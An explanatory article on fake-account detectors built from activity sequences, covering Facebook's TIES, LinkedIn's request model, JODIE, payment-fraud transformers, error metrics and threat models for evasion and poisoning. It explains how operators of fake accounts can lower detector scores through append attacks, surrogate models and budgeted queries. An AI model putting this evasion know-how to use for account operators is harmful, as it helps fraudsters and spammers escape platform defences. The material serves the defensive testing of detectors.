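# Fake-account detectors built on activity sequences: testing and improving their resistance to evasion and data poisoning

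## Fake accounts, activity sequences and embeddings

Fake-account detection separates accounts that deceive or abuse other users from the accounts of ordinary people. Large platforms automate it with classifiers, programs that use data about an account to label it, for example as "fake" or "genuine". Many classifiers use the account's profile or its place in the network of friends and followers. Newer ones use the activity sequence, the time-ordered list of an account's posts, actions or payments. A neural network turns this sequence into a fixed-length row of numbers, the account embedding, and a smaller network turns the embedding into a prediction. People who run fake accounts choose much of what goes into the sequence, so they can try to steer the prediction. Researchers therefore need to study how far they can steer it and what a platform can do to limit this.

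### What counts as a fake or abusive account

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, defines fake accounts broadly. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* includes accounts "created with malicious intent to violate our policies", as well as personal profiles that represent a business, an organisation or a pet. Some of these, such as pet profiles, are harmless, and Meta gives priority to accounts that seek to cause harm, many of which exist to send spam for money.

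Academic studies use these terms even more loosely. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2025), in *Graph-Based Fake Account Detection*, a survey of the field, note that different studies use "bots", "sybils", "sock puppets" and "counterfeit accounts" to mean much the same thing. Strictly, a bot is an account operated by software, a sock puppet is an extra identity for someone who already has one, and a sybil is one of many identities under a single operator. An account can fit one of these definitions and be harmless, as a weather bot is, while a real person using their own name can sell fraudulent product reviews or vandalise encyclopedia pages. Georgia Tech's *Research Finds Models Used to Detect Malicious Users on Popular Social Sites* groups fake accounts, spammers, vandal editors and fraudsters as malicious users, which is closer to what a behaviour-based detector is meant to find.

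People use fake accounts mostly for commercial or political purposes. Scammers need them to impersonate real people, build false credibility and reach more victims, according to Meta's *Our Policies Against Scams and Fraud* (2026). Other fake accounts inflate influencers' follower counts. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan cite an estimate that fake engagement cost advertisers $1.3 billion in 2019.

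The number of fake accounts depends on what one counts. In its *Report March 2026* (2026), which it filed under the European Union's code of conduct on disinformation and updated in June 2026, Meta estimated that fake accounts made up about 5% of Facebook's worldwide daily active people in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 4% in the third. It took action against 1.1 billion fake accounts that quarter, up from 692 million the quarter before. This second figure counts only the accounts Meta caught, so it varies with the volume of attempts and is a poor measure of how many accounts got through. It also leaves out the sign-ups Meta blocked, which run to millions a day. TikTok's US business reports both removed accounts and blocked sign-ups. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok US shares second-quarter account enforcement data*, it removed more than 14 million fake accounts in the second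 quarter of 2026 and stopped nearly 65 million spam accounts at creation.

A new account has no activity sequence, so a platform that blocks fakes at sign-up has to rely on other signals, such as a shared internet address. A sequence-based detector can work only after the account has done something, whether an early burst of friend requests or months of posting. By then, sign-up blocking has already removed the crudest fakes.

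### From five actions to a decision

Suppose someone opens an account in the name of Lena and uses it for four minutes. The platform's raw log holds five lines. To use them, the platform converts each line into an event vector, a short row of numbers. In this invented example, the vector has three numbers: *reach* (0 for following a page, 0.5 for a friend request, 1 for a private message), *stranger* (1 if the action goes to a person who shares no friends with Lena, otherwise 0) and *haste* (1 / (1 + minutes since the previous action)). No action comes before the first one, so its haste is set to 0.

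| Time | Action | Target | Event vector (reach, stranger, haste) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Follow | A bank's public page | (0, 0, 0) |
| 09:01 | Friend request | Ana | (0.5, 1, 0.5) |
| 09:02 | Friend request | Ben | (0.5, 1, 0.5) |
| 09:03 | Friend request | Chloe | (0.5, 1, 0.5) |
| 09:04 | Message with a link | Ana | (1, 1, 0.5) |

The format is a small version of the one in TIES (Noorshams, Verma and Hofleitner, 2020), a Facebook model built from triplets of source, target and action, with added features such as the time gap. In a working system, the vectors are far longer, and training, rather than a person, sets most of their values.

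The next part of the model, the sequence encoder, turns the whole list into one embedding. For each event, Lena's encoder halves the running total and then adds the new event vector. The total is (0, 0, 0) after the follow, then (0.5, 1, 0.5), (0.75, 1.5, 0.75) and (0.875, 1.75, 0.875) after the next three events, and about (1.44, 1.88, 0.94) after the message. This final total is Lena's account embedding. The encoder is a crude recurrent encoder, meaning it works through the events in order and carries a summary forward from each step to the next.

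To get a score, the model weights the three numbers and adds them up. Here the sum is reach plus stranger plus twice haste, minus 3, which gives 2.19. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−s) for a sum s, converts any sum to a score between 0 and 1, and it converts 2.19 to 0.90. The platform has set its threshold at 0.8, so it flags Lena. The model produces only the score, so the platform has to choose the threshold and decide what to do about a flagged account, such as suspending it, demanding a phone number or passing the case to a human reviewer.

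### What order and timing add

A static profile of Lena would show a name, a photograph, a short biography and perhaps some totals: one follow, three friend requests, one message. The operator can choose the first three freely, and image and text generators now make convincing ones easy to produce. The totals are harder to fake, but they don't show the pattern of activity. If Lena had taken the same five actions in the same order at a rate of one a day, the totals would be identical, but haste would fall almost to zero and the score would drop from 0.90 to 0.58. Many genuine newcomers add three people and write to one of them in their first week, but few do it in four minutes.

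The order of events affects the encoder's output independently of their speed. If the follow moves from the start of the list to the end and the one-minute gaps stay the same, the encoder returns 0.63, because the halving rule gives the most weight to the last event. Real encoders learn subtler dependencies, such as the difference between a link sent right after a friend request is accepted and a link sent to a long-standing friend. The sequence can also include what other people do to the account, such as rejecting its requests or blocking its messages, which the operator does not choose.

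Static features can capture some of the order and timing of events. An engineer can define a feature such as "friend requests in the first hour" and give it to an ordinary classifier, and platforms do build such features. The argument for a sequence encoder is that it can pick up patterns that nobody thought to specify. There is some direct evidence that order itself helps. When Noorshams and colleagues compared encoders on fake accounts at Facebook, a recurrent encoder did better than one that treated the events as an unordered set, although other differences between the two networks may explain part of the gap.

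### The vocabulary of attacks

Lena's operator can easily lower the score. The next morning the account likes a post on a public page, an event whose vector is (0, 0, 0) to about three decimal places. The encoder halves its total and adds almost nothing, so the score falls to 0.40, well under the threshold, even though the message with the link is still in Ana's inbox.

This is evasion, which means changing an account's input to a trained model so that the model misclassifies the account. Specifically, it is an append attack, which only adds new events to the end of a sequence. The invented encoder is unusually easy to fool, and experiments are needed to determine how far trained encoders share this weakness.

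Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts the training data or the training process so that the resulting model makes errors. For example, an operator might run several hundred accounts that send bursts of friend requests but never do anything reportable, hoping the platform will label them genuine and train its next model on them. A backdoor is a hidden pattern, planted by poisoning, that makes the model produce the attacker's chosen output whenever the pattern appears in the input.

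Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the target model's parameters, the numbers set in training, and can calculate which change to the input would lower the score most. Outsiders normally lack this access and must use a black-box attack, which works without the parameters. A common method is to train a surrogate model that imitates the target, design the attack against the surrogate, and then try it on the target. This works only to the extent that the two models make the same mistakes.

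### Counting a detector's errors

Testing a detector means running it on accounts already known to be real or fake and counting its correct and incorrect classifications. For example, a test set might contain 10,000 accounts, 500 of them fake, which matches the 5% share that Meta estimates for Facebook.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Genuine accounts | 190 | 9,310 | 9,500 |

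Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are fake, here 400 out of 590, or 0.68. Recall is the share of fake accounts that the detector flags, 400 out of 500, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.73. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a detector cannot get a good F1 by flagging every account. The false-positive rate is the share of genuine accounts that the detector flags, 190 out of 9,500, or 2%.

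This detector's plain accuracy, the share of all accounts it labels correctly, is 97%. A detector that never flagged anything would score 95%, which is why people in the field make little use of this measure.

With a false-positive rate of 2%, almost a third of the flagged accounts belong to innocent people, because there are nineteen genuine accounts for every fake one. On a service with two billion genuine accounts, the same rate would wrongly flag 40 million of them. Precision depends heavily on the mix of accounts in the test. If half the accounts were fake, and recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same, the invented detector's precision would rise to 0.98. Research datasets often contain a much higher share of fakes than a platform does. One account in five was fake in the Facebook data of Noorshams and colleagues, who point out that the sample does not match the true distribution.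 With that mix, the invented detector would have a precision of 0.91.

Companies' published figures need the same care. Meta says that it found 99.9% of the fake accounts it removed in the fourth quarter of 2025 before anyone reported them. This percentage covers only accounts that Meta removed, so it doesn't measure recall, which would require a count of the fakes that Meta missed. The first-half edition of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision on Facebook at around 91%, which means that roughly one action in eleven was a mistake, but that figure covers enforcement in general rather than fake accounts in particular.

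All these numbers are for a single threshold. If raising it leaves 250 fake and 25 genuine accounts flagged, precision rises to 0.91 and recall falls to 0.50. Plotting precision against recall at every threshold gives a curve, which can be summarized by the area under it (the precision-recall area under the curve). A perfect detector scores 1, and one that ranks accounts at random scores about the share of fakes in the data, here 0.05. The order-blind encoder at Facebook scored about 0.03 lower than the recurrent one. The measure is useful for comparing models before anyone has chosen a threshold, but a detector judges each account at only one threshold, and two models with equal areas can perform quite differently there.

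The attack rate is the share of correctly classified sequences whose predicted label an attack flips. If an append attack pushed 100 of the 400 correctly flagged fakes below the threshold, its attack rate on the fakes would be 25%, and the detector's recall would fall from 0.80 to 0.60.

### Why an account is not an image

Much of what researchers know about fooling neural networks comes from image classifiers. The standard white-box attack on these classifiers computes how the score responds to each pixel, then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that pushes the classifier towards an error. The label changes, although the picture looks the same to a person. Three features of accounts make it hard to apply this attack directly to fake-account detectors.

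Events are discrete, so an attacker can't change them by tiny amounts, as they could by making a pixel 1% brighter. In Lena's model, a reach of 0.73 might be the best value for lowering some score, but no available action has that value. The attacker has to search among real actions, or real words in posts, and each choice moves the embedding in a jump. Timing is the exception, since an operator can lengthen the gap between events by any amount.

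An attacker can also alter any part of an image, but can't change most of an activity sequence because the platform stores the log on its own servers. Deleting a post may hide it from users without removing it from the log. The attacker can usually add events, however, and this sometimes removes old ones from the detector's input, because encoders tend to accept a limited number of events and drop the oldest. In one of their Facebook tests, Noorshams and colleagues kept the last 512 events. Pushing an incriminating message out of a window that size takes several hundred more actions.

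Finally, an altered account must still serve its operator's purpose, whereas an altered image only has to be misclassified. A spam account that only likes public pages will evade detection, but it won't sell anything. Lena's score was 0.40 after the harmless like, but it returns to 0.90 if the account then sends links to two more strangers, a minute apart.

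## Building a detector from activity sequences

A person wrote the rule for Lena's encoder, which halves the running total and then adds the new event. A working detector learns its rule in training, along with most of the numbers that describe each event. Few platforms have published how they train such detectors to find fake accounts. One of the most detailed descriptions comes from Facebook, where Noorshams and colleagues built TIES (Temporal Interaction Embeddings) and tested it on fake accounts, misinformation and unpaid advertising bills.

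### Turning events into numbers

In TIES, the account under inspection is the source, written u, and the person, post or page at the other end of an interaction is the target, v. The activity sequence is a list

(u, v₁, a₁, f₁), (u, v₂, a₂, f₂), …, (u, v_T, a_T, f_T),

where aₜ is the action at step t, fₜ holds any extra features, such as the time between actions, and T is the number of events. Either side can start an action, and sending a friend request can count as a different action from receiving one.

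Each part of an event needs a vector. The vector for each action type starts as random numbers, which training adjusts until they help separate fake accounts from real ones. Nobody has to decide in advance how a message compares with a follow, as someone had to for the invented *reach* feature.

The same method does not scale to accounts, because Facebook has billions of them and Noorshams and colleagues put the practical limit at a few million separate vectors. TIES therefore takes the source and target vectors from a second model, which Facebook trains beforehand on its social graph, the network of friendships, group memberships and other ties that change slowly.

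The graph software, PyTorch-BigGraph, gives each edge e of the graph a score f(e), which it computes from the vectors of the two entities and of the relation between them. For every real edge, such as Ana's friendship with Ben, it makes false edges e′ by swapping one end for a random entity. Training then minimises the sum, over all real edges and their false versions, of

max(0, λ − f(e) + f(e′)).

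This term falls to zero once the real edge outscores the false one by the margin λ. Entities with similar connections end up with similar vectors. Lena's account is four minutes old and has hardly any connections, so its vector carries little information. The vectors of Ana, Ben and Chloe carry more, and might show that the three have nothing in common.

TIES then joins the pieces end to end:

xₜ = [e(u), e(vₜ), e(aₜ), Δₜ],

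where e(·) is the vector for an entity or action and Δₜ is the time gap. A platform can append text or image features in the same way. Stacking the event vectors gives a table of numbers, X, with one row per event.

### From the sequence to a score

The rest of the model turns X into the account embedding z and then into a score:

H = Encoder(X), Z = Attention(H), z = Pooling(Z), p = f(z).

The encoder replaces each event's row with a new one that takes the other events into account. Noorshams and colleagues tried three kinds. The first was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent encoder that reads events one at a time, as Lena's encoder does, but learns at each step what to keep and what to discard. Theirs also read the list backwards. The second, a convolutional encoder, slides a small filter along the sequence to detect short patterns. In the fake-account test, it had three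 layers of filters, each five events wide, so a row could reflect at most 13 neighbouring events. The third, DeepSets, passes each event through a small network, adds up the results and passes the sum through another network. It ignores order but still receives the time gaps, so it can distinguish a burst of activity from a slow week.

The attention layer recomputes each row as a weighted average of all the rows, with weights that depend on the rows' content. The row for a link at step 400 can therefore use information from a friend request at step 20. A convolutional encoder of this size could not connect events that far apart by itself. Engineers can also plot the weights to see which events the model used most.

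Pooling combines the rows into one by taking their mean, maximum or sum. If pooling were applied directly to Lena's five original event vectors, the mean would be (0.5, 0.8, 0.4) and the maximum would be (1, 1, 0.5).

A small network f converts the pooled embedding to a score p between 0 and 1. For an account with label l, where 1 means fake and 0 genuine, a standard training loss is binary cross-entropy:

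−l log p − (1 − l) log(1 − p).

If Lena is fake, a score of 0.90 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.40 gives 0.92. Training lowers the total loss over all labelled accounts. The Facebook team gave extra weight to the rarer class so that the model couldn't do well by classifying nearly every account as genuine.

### What the sequence added at Facebook

For the fake-account test, Noorshams and colleagues took 2.5 million accounts, 80% good and 20% fake, and recorded 44 types of action, such as liking a post, following a page, messaging and friending. They compared TIES with one of Facebook's existing models for fake engagement, a multilayer classifier with over 1,000 engineered features, including account metadata and activity statistics.

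TIES was trained on 2 million accounts. A logistic regression, fitted on another 250,000, took only two inputs, the TIES score and the existing model's score. It needed separate accounts because a model's scores are misleadingly accurate on its own training data. The last 250,000 accounts were the test set. Each result is the difference from the existing model in the area under the precision-recall curve, taken as the median over several random splits.

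| TIES encoder | TIES alone | TIES and existing model combined |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | −0.052 | +0.011 |
| Convolutional | −0.057 | +0.009 |
| DeepSets | −0.086 | +0.006 |

With every encoder, the sequence model alone performed worse than the engineered features. Combining the two gave a small gain, well outside the variation between splits. The sequence therefore holds some information that a thousand engineered features missed, but it can't replace those features.

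The gain's importance depends on the existing model's score, which Facebook didn't publish. An extra 0.011 would close more than a fifth of the gap to a perfect score if the existing model scored 0.95, but less than 4% if it scored 0.70. The data was also split randomly rather than chronologically, so the model was trained and tested on accounts from the same period. A test on later accounts would probably be harder, because operators of fake accounts change their methods.

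The other two tests help to explain when a sequence is useful. For misinformation, the source was a post and the events were eight kinds of reaction to it, such as likes, comments and shares. TIES alone scored 0.10 to 0.12 below a model that used the post's text and images, but the two combined scored 0.039 to 0.047 above that model. For advertisers who failed to pay, TIES alone scored 0.067 to 0.114 below the existing model, and the combination scored only 0.006 to 0.009 above it. The sequence added most where the existing model used no behavioural data, and less where engineers had already summarised the activity in hundreds or thousands of features.

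### LinkedIn's request sequences

LinkedIn uses a lower-level record: the requests that a member's browser sends to its servers. The type, order and timing of these requests form the activity sequence. *Deep learning to detect abusive sequences of user activity in online network*, a patent from LinkedIn's parent company, Microsoft, describes the method. Software reduces each requested address to a type, such as "profile view", then replaces the type with its popularity rank. If profile views are the third most common request across all members, each one becomes a 3.

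A convolutional layer scans the whole sequence for short suspicious runs of requests. Max pooling shortens its output, the model adds the time gaps, and an LSTM processes the result and passes it to a final layer that outputs an abuse score. Some requests are calls between the software and the server that don't correspond to any visible action by the member. Microsoft counts these among the signals that hand-made features tend to lose.

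*Using deep learning to detect abusive sequences of member activity* (2021), a page by a LinkedIn engineer, confirms that the company put such a model into production against automated abuse. LinkedIn first used it to find logged-in accounts that were scraping other members' profiles, or copying them in bulk, according to the company's summary of a talk on the system. Some scrapers use fake accounts and others automate real ones with a browser extension, so the model detects automation rather than false identity. The summary mentions results but gives no figures. Analytics India Magazine's *How LinkedIn Leverages DL To Detect Abusive Accounts* reproduces a LinkedIn illustration of 200 requests from an abusive member and 200 from an ordinary one. LinkedIn coloured each request by how common its type was, to make the difference in pattern visible.

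Labelling is difficult because a reviewer can recognise spam by reading it but can't easily tell from a list of page requests whether someone is scraping. Microsoft takes its labels from an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at random and treats points isolated after few splits as outliers. This produces many labels with little effort, but the LSTM then learns partly to imitate an outlier detector, and a recruiter who views hundreds of profiles by hand could also be an outlier.

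### Learning by predicting behaviour

TIES and LinkedIn's model both need a label for every training sequence. Labels arrive late, cost money to produce, and wrongly mark as genuine every fake account that the platform missed. A model can instead be trained without these labels to predict each event from the ones before it, because the log already contains the correct answer. A much smaller set of labelled accounts may then be enough to train a classifier to recognise which of the model's embeddings are associated with abuse.

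An early example is JODIE, which Kumar, Zhang and Leskovec (2019), in *Predicting Dynamic Embedding Trajectory in Temporal Interaction Networks*, designed for users and the "items" they interact with, such as Reddit forums or Wikipedia pages. JODIE keeps an embedding for every user and every item and changes both whenever they meet. If user u interacts with item i at time t, two recurrent networks compute

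u(t) = σ(W₁u(t⁻) + W₂i(t⁻) + W₃f + W₄Δᵤ),

i(t) = σ(V₁i(t⁻) + V₂u(t⁻) + V₃f + V₄Δᵢ).

t⁻ means the moment just before the interaction, f describes the interaction (the text of a post, for example), and each Δ is the time since that user's or item's previous interaction. Training sets the matrices W and V, and σ maps each result to a value between 0 and 1. Because the user's and item's embeddings are each used to update the other, the embedding of a page that attracts vandals contains some information about them, and some of that information passes into the embedding of the next person to edit the page.

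Between interactions, JODIE shifts the user's embedding according to how much time has passed:

û(t + Δ) = (1 + w) ∗ u(t), with w = W_pΔ,

where ∗ multiplies the two vectors number by number. A linear layer then predicts the embedding of the next item from this shifted embedding, together with the last item's embedding and a fixed vector for each of the two. The loss is mainly the distance between the predicted and actual item embeddings, with penalties for sudden jumps. To predict bans, Kumar and colleagues added a second output and a cross-entropy loss on the ban labels.

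JODIE was tested on predicting whether an interaction would be a user's last before a ban, using one month of data each from Wikipedia and Reddit. Performance was measured by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. JODIE scored 0.831 on Wikipedia and 0.599 on Reddit, against 0.804 and 0.586 for the next-best model. The Reddit score is not far above guessing, and with only 366 bans in 672,447 interactions, a platform could not act on the predictions. JODIE's lead over the next-best model is uncertain because the test used only the final fifth of the interactions, which would hold about 70 Reddit bans and 40 Wikipedia bans if they were evenly spread.

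Noorshams and colleagues considered scale JODIE's main limitation. Two users who interact with the same item affect each other's embeddings, so JODIE can't simply process users in parallel. Kumar and colleagues reduced this problem by processing together interactions that share no user or item, which cut one training pass over the Reddit data from 43.5 to 5.1 minutes. Facebook, however, handles trillions of interactions a day.

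### Payment models of 2025 and 2026

Payment companies have since applied behaviour prediction on a much larger scale. Their models usually score a single payment rather than an account, and the label often comes from a chargeback, in which a bank reverses a payment after a dispute. These models are therefore evidence about the training method, and only indirectly about fake accounts. However, they come with results from live trials, which are rare in work on social media.

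*PANTHER* (2025), a paper from WeChat Pay and several universities, treats each payment as a word that combines the payment channel, amount band, merchant type and merchant risk level. Of about 2 million possible combinations, the 60,000 most common cover over 96% of payments. The model is a transformer, a network built mainly from attention layers, with an added convolutional module for weekly and daily routines. It trains on 5.3 billion payments by 38 million users and minimises −log Pr(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, profile), the penalty for assigning a low probability to the actual next payment. A second loss pulls together the embeddings of users of similar age and region. The model's top prediction for the next payment is correct 24.5% of the time, against 19.5% for a plain transformer.

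For fraud detection, WeChat Pay computes each user's long-term embedding in advance and stores it. When a payment arrives, a small classifier combines this embedding with the payment's details, the last 100 transactions and a measure of how far the payment departs from the model's prediction. In a ten-day live trial, the new system caught 109.5% more fraud than its predecessor among the riskiest 0.01% of payments, 38.6% more among the riskiest 0.1% and 12.1% more among the riskiest 1%. These relative gains don't show what share of fraud either system caught.

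Yeh, Saini and colleagues (2025) trained Visa's *TREASURE*, a transformer, on about six billion transactions to forecast 16 attributes of the next transaction, such as its merchant and amount. It also predicts two signals from the payment network about the current transaction. Such signals include whether the bank approved or declined it. The model also flags transactions that don't fit the cardholder's normal behaviour, and training prioritises this task over the others.

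TREASURE beat Visa's deployed system by 111% on an undisclosed measure of abnormal-behaviour detection. The test was offline and used one later month of data, and Visa was still working towards full deployment. Predicting behaviour accounts for the smaller part of the gain, because a version that Yeh and colleagues trained only to detect abnormal transactions beat the deployed system by 96%. The balance between tasks mattered more, since performance fell to less than a fifth of the deployed system's when every prediction had equal weight.

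Ant International's TRIDENT-Seq doesn't predict the next event at all. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TRIDENT-Seq*, split each payment history into its older 60%, the prefix, and the remaining 40%, the future. They reduced the future to 24 statistics, covering amounts, timing and how often the user switched cards or devices. The model has to pick out the true future of each prefix from a set of candidates, and its main loss is

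−log [exp(pᵢ·qᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(pᵢ·qⱼ/τ)],

where pᵢ is the vector for prefix i, qⱼ is the vector for candidate future j, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the model must choose. The loss is low when a prefix matches its own future much better than the others.

The choice of candidates strongly affected the results. If they come from random users, the model can often find the right one by volume alone, because someone who made three payments last month is unlikely to make three hundred this month. Han and colleagues therefore used candidates with similar numbers of payments, amounts and timing. On a digital-wallet business, with 10% of the training labels, the model then caught 24.6% of the risk in the highest-scoring 0.5% of traffic, compared with 5.6% with random candidates. A fake-account model could learn the same shortcut, separating busy accounts from quiet ones.

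The main benefit of pretraining was that the model needed fewer labels. In the main wallet comparison, the pretrained model caught 27.8% of the risk after fine-tuning on 76 confirmed cases, while an identical network without pretraining caught 10.4% using all 732. The advantage was smaller on a shopping business with many more labels, where a rival model that predicts the fields of the next event did better than TRIDENT-Seq when both used all the labels.

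Ant International ran a live trial from June to October 2026, randomly assigning about 28 million transactions to three systems. Chargebacks as a share of payment value were 37.7% lower under TRIDENT-Seq than under the previous tree-based system, and overall losses were 37.9% lower. No system blocked payments to small and medium-sized merchants during the first eight weeks, because a blocked payment can't produce a chargeback and so leaves no evidence of whether it was fraud. In that period, the 0.5% of transactions that TRIDENT-Seq scored as riskiest included 29.8% of the risky ones, compared with 7.4% for the old system. The trial compares whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. Some chargebacks take months to arrive, and the latest transactions had only 11 days of follow-up.

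In the small merchants' test traffic, 77% had no payment history, so a sequence model had no input to work with. The other 23% accounted for 86% of the risk. It is unknown whether fake accounts on a social network follow the same pattern, since many of them do harm soon after sign-up.

### What each design choice buys

Choosing an encoder is mostly a trade-off between accuracy and computation. In Facebook's fake-account test, replacing the recurrent encoder with DeepSets halved the gain over the existing model but gave the fastest scoring of the three encoders. The convolutional encoder kept most of the gain and avoids the LSTM's slow step-by-step training. More elaborate recurrent networks don't always help. Kumar and colleagues found that LSTMs did no better in JODIE than a plain recurrent network with fewer parameters.

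Visa's comparison favours transformers far more clearly. With a transformer, TREASURE scored 2.12 times the deployed system's result on abnormal behaviour, against 1.44 times with an LSTM and 1.40 with a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM. Visa had billions of transactions to train on, and the margin could be narrower on a smaller dataset. Transformers also need more computing power to run. TIES can score accounts on ordinary processors, spread over up to 200 machines, whereas TRIDENT-Seq has 93 million parameters and takes 47 milliseconds on a graphics processor for an average payment. That is acceptable when each payment needs one decision, but rescoring billions of accounts after every few actions would take a lot of computing power.

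In a transformer, computation grows faster than window length, the number of events the model reads. Attention compares every event with every other, so reading 512 events takes about 26 times as many comparisons as reading 100. TREASURE reads at most 512 transactions, which covers more than two years for most cardholders, and TRIDENT-Seq reads at most 300. On a social network, where a busy user may like dozens of posts a day, 512 events might cover only a few weeks. WeChat Pay partly avoids this problem by storing an embedding that summarises older behaviour, while the live classifier reads only 100 transactions. This setup adds 5 milliseconds to the previous system's response time.

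Pooling takes almost no computation, and Noorshams and colleagues list the mean, maximum and sum as options without comparing their accuracy. The mean describes the account's typical behaviour, but an attacker can dilute it with harmless events. The maximum keeps the most extreme value in each column, however long the sequence grows. Instead of using a fixed rule, TRIDENT-Seq adds a marker to the start of the sequence and uses the transformer's output for that marker as the embedding, so the model learns how much weight to give each event. In LinkedIn's model, pooling before the recurrent layer saves time because the LSTM has fewer steps to process.

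A warm start begins each new round of training from the previous model's parameters instead of random ones. Noorshams and colleagues use it to keep embeddings relatively consistent over time, because if the numbers changed meaning at every retraining, each classifier that takes the embedding as an input would need retraining too. They give no figure for its effect on accuracy. TRIDENT-Seq's large gain from pretraining also comes from a better starting point, but the earlier training there had a different task, so the gain is weak evidence about routine retraining.

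### What is public about current use

Facebook added the TIES score as an input to its existing models, which matches the test results. Noorshams, Verma and Hofleitner (2020) wrote in *Leveraging online social interactions for enhancing integrity at Facebook* that "TIES features have been deployed into production since". Later research papers repeat this in the present tense. *ROBAD* (2025), which proposes a sturdier detector for sequences of posts, describes TIES as a model "used in production at Facebook", but its source is the 2020 paper. *Deep Entity Classification*, by Xu, Goossen and colleagues at Facebook, describes a separate classifier for abusive accounts, which they designed with manipulation in mind.

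Meta has not said publicly whether TIES, or a successor to it, still scores accounts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions tests of "more advanced AI systems", but the phrase is too general to identify any model. Meta still works on user sequences, but its *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) is about ranking advertisements.

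## Stating what an attacker can change, know and spend

Platforms publish little about their current detectors, so researchers mostly attack copies they trained themselves. Each result holds only for the kind of attacker they assumed. A threat model is a written statement of those assumptions, made before testing starts. For a fake-account detector, it should cover what the attacker wants, which changes they can make to an activity sequence, what they know about the model, what they learn from bans, and what each event costs them.

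### Goals

An operator might want to hide one account, hide many, or get honest accounts flagged, and these goals call for different measurements. The operator of a single account with a large following may spend heavily to protect it, so a tester should check whether any affordable attack works. An operator with a thousand spam accounts can lose half of them and still make money, so the share of accounts that survive and the cost of each survivor matter more.

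To get an honest account flagged, an attacker has to act on it from outside. A sequence in TIES includes actions that other people start, so if fake accounts send someone many friend requests, those requests become part of the victim's record. If this works on enough people, there could be more false alarms than human reviewers can handle. Mass false flagging could cause both an "integrity violation" and an "availability breakdown", two terms from the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. The first means forcing wrong predictions, and the second means disrupting other people's access to a service.

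Published attack success rates sometimes mix these goals. He, Ahamad and Kumar (2021) test *PETGEN*, an attack that adds one generated post to the end of a user's history, and count a change in the detector's label in either direction as a success. Few honest users would try to get themselves flagged, so a platform worried about malicious accounts escaping detection needs the success rate on malicious users alone.

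### Permitted changes

The easiest assumption to justify is that an attacker can add events to the end of a sequence. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021) note that a bank customer can often only add transactions to the end of the record. They also test attacks that replace past transactions, which would require access to the bank's records.

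Whether an attacker can delete or edit events depends on whether the detector reads the platform's stored log or only what is still public, as an outside researcher's model does. He et al. rule out attacks that edit old posts partly because Twitter users could not edit tweets at the time. Other sites allow edits, but if the site stores every version and the detector treats each edit as a new event, editing a post just appends an event to the sequence.

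An operator can also delay future events but can't backdate past ones. Waiting costs nothing directly, although it postpones whatever the account earns. Timing also limits appending, because a burst of harmless events may itself look suspicious.

Interactions from other people need the most care. As Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan explain, an operator can give a fake account any profile and send any number of friend requests from it, but the recipients decide whether to accept. The operator's other accounts will always accept, and some strangers will too. The threat model should therefore separate interactions the operator can produce at will from those that depend on honest users.

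### Knowledge

NIST places grey-box attackers between white-box and black-box ones. A grey-box attacker might know the model's architecture but not its parameters. Testers still run white-box attacks to find the worst case.

An attack called "black-box" can still assume that the attacker knows a lot. Fursov and colleagues use the term for an attacker who trains a surrogate model on 35% of a bank's data while the bank trains its own model on the other 65%. The attacker never sees the target model's parameters but has thousands of correctly labelled customers from the same bank. An operator of fake accounts would rarely have the platform's labels, so this setup is closer to a grey-box attack.

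Assuming that the attacker knows too little is also a mistake. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which broke seven published defences, recommends assuming that the attacker at least knows the architecture and training algorithm and can query the model. Facebook's case supports this advice, because Noorshams and colleagues published the design of TIES down to the number of layers and the learning rate.

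### Feedback from bans

Many experiments let the attacker submit an input and see the model's exact score. On a real platform, someone running fake accounts usually learns only whether each account survives. They may find out days later, and a ban may have another cause, such as a shared internet address. Even so, an attacker with many accounts can compare posting patterns. If 40 of 50 accounts survive with one pattern and only 20 of 50 with another, the attacker knows to use the first.

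This kind of testing costs accounts. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) gives the attacker's cost as

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of queries, c₀ is the basic cost of each, Q_flagged is the number that the system flags, and c_flagged is the much larger added cost of a flag, such as a suspended account. Suppose a query costs $0.05 and a flag adds $5. An attack with 1,000 queries and 400 flags costs $2,050. A stealthier one with 20,000 queries and 40 flags costs $1,200. If each query costs $0.50 instead, the first attack costs $2,500 and the stealthy one $10,200.

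*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) raises this second problem: some stealthy attacks make millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, and the unflagged queries add up. The formula also leaves out how defenders react to flags. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flags are enough to alert defenders, who can respond with rate limits, block lists and human review. A threat model should therefore cap the number of flags as well as their price.

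### Cost per event

*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) limits how much an attacker can spend. The cost of an attack is the sum of the costs of its individual changes, and its utility is the gain from success minus that cost. An attacker can also subtract the expected loss from getting caught. Research on images usually limits an attacker to changes that people won't notice, which makes little sense for accounts because nobody compares an account with an earlier version of itself.

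A test on a Twitter bot detector used prices estimated from underground markets for accounts. Changing the number of likes or retweets per tweet cost $0.025, and changing the number of tweets or replies cost $2. Averaged over three types of model, the attack fooled the detector on 80% of correctly classified accounts with a budget of $1,000 per account, and on 85% with $10,000. It worked on only 22% when the cost could not exceed the gain, which was set to the account's follower count. This in effect values each follower at a dollar, and the 22% depends heavily on that choice.

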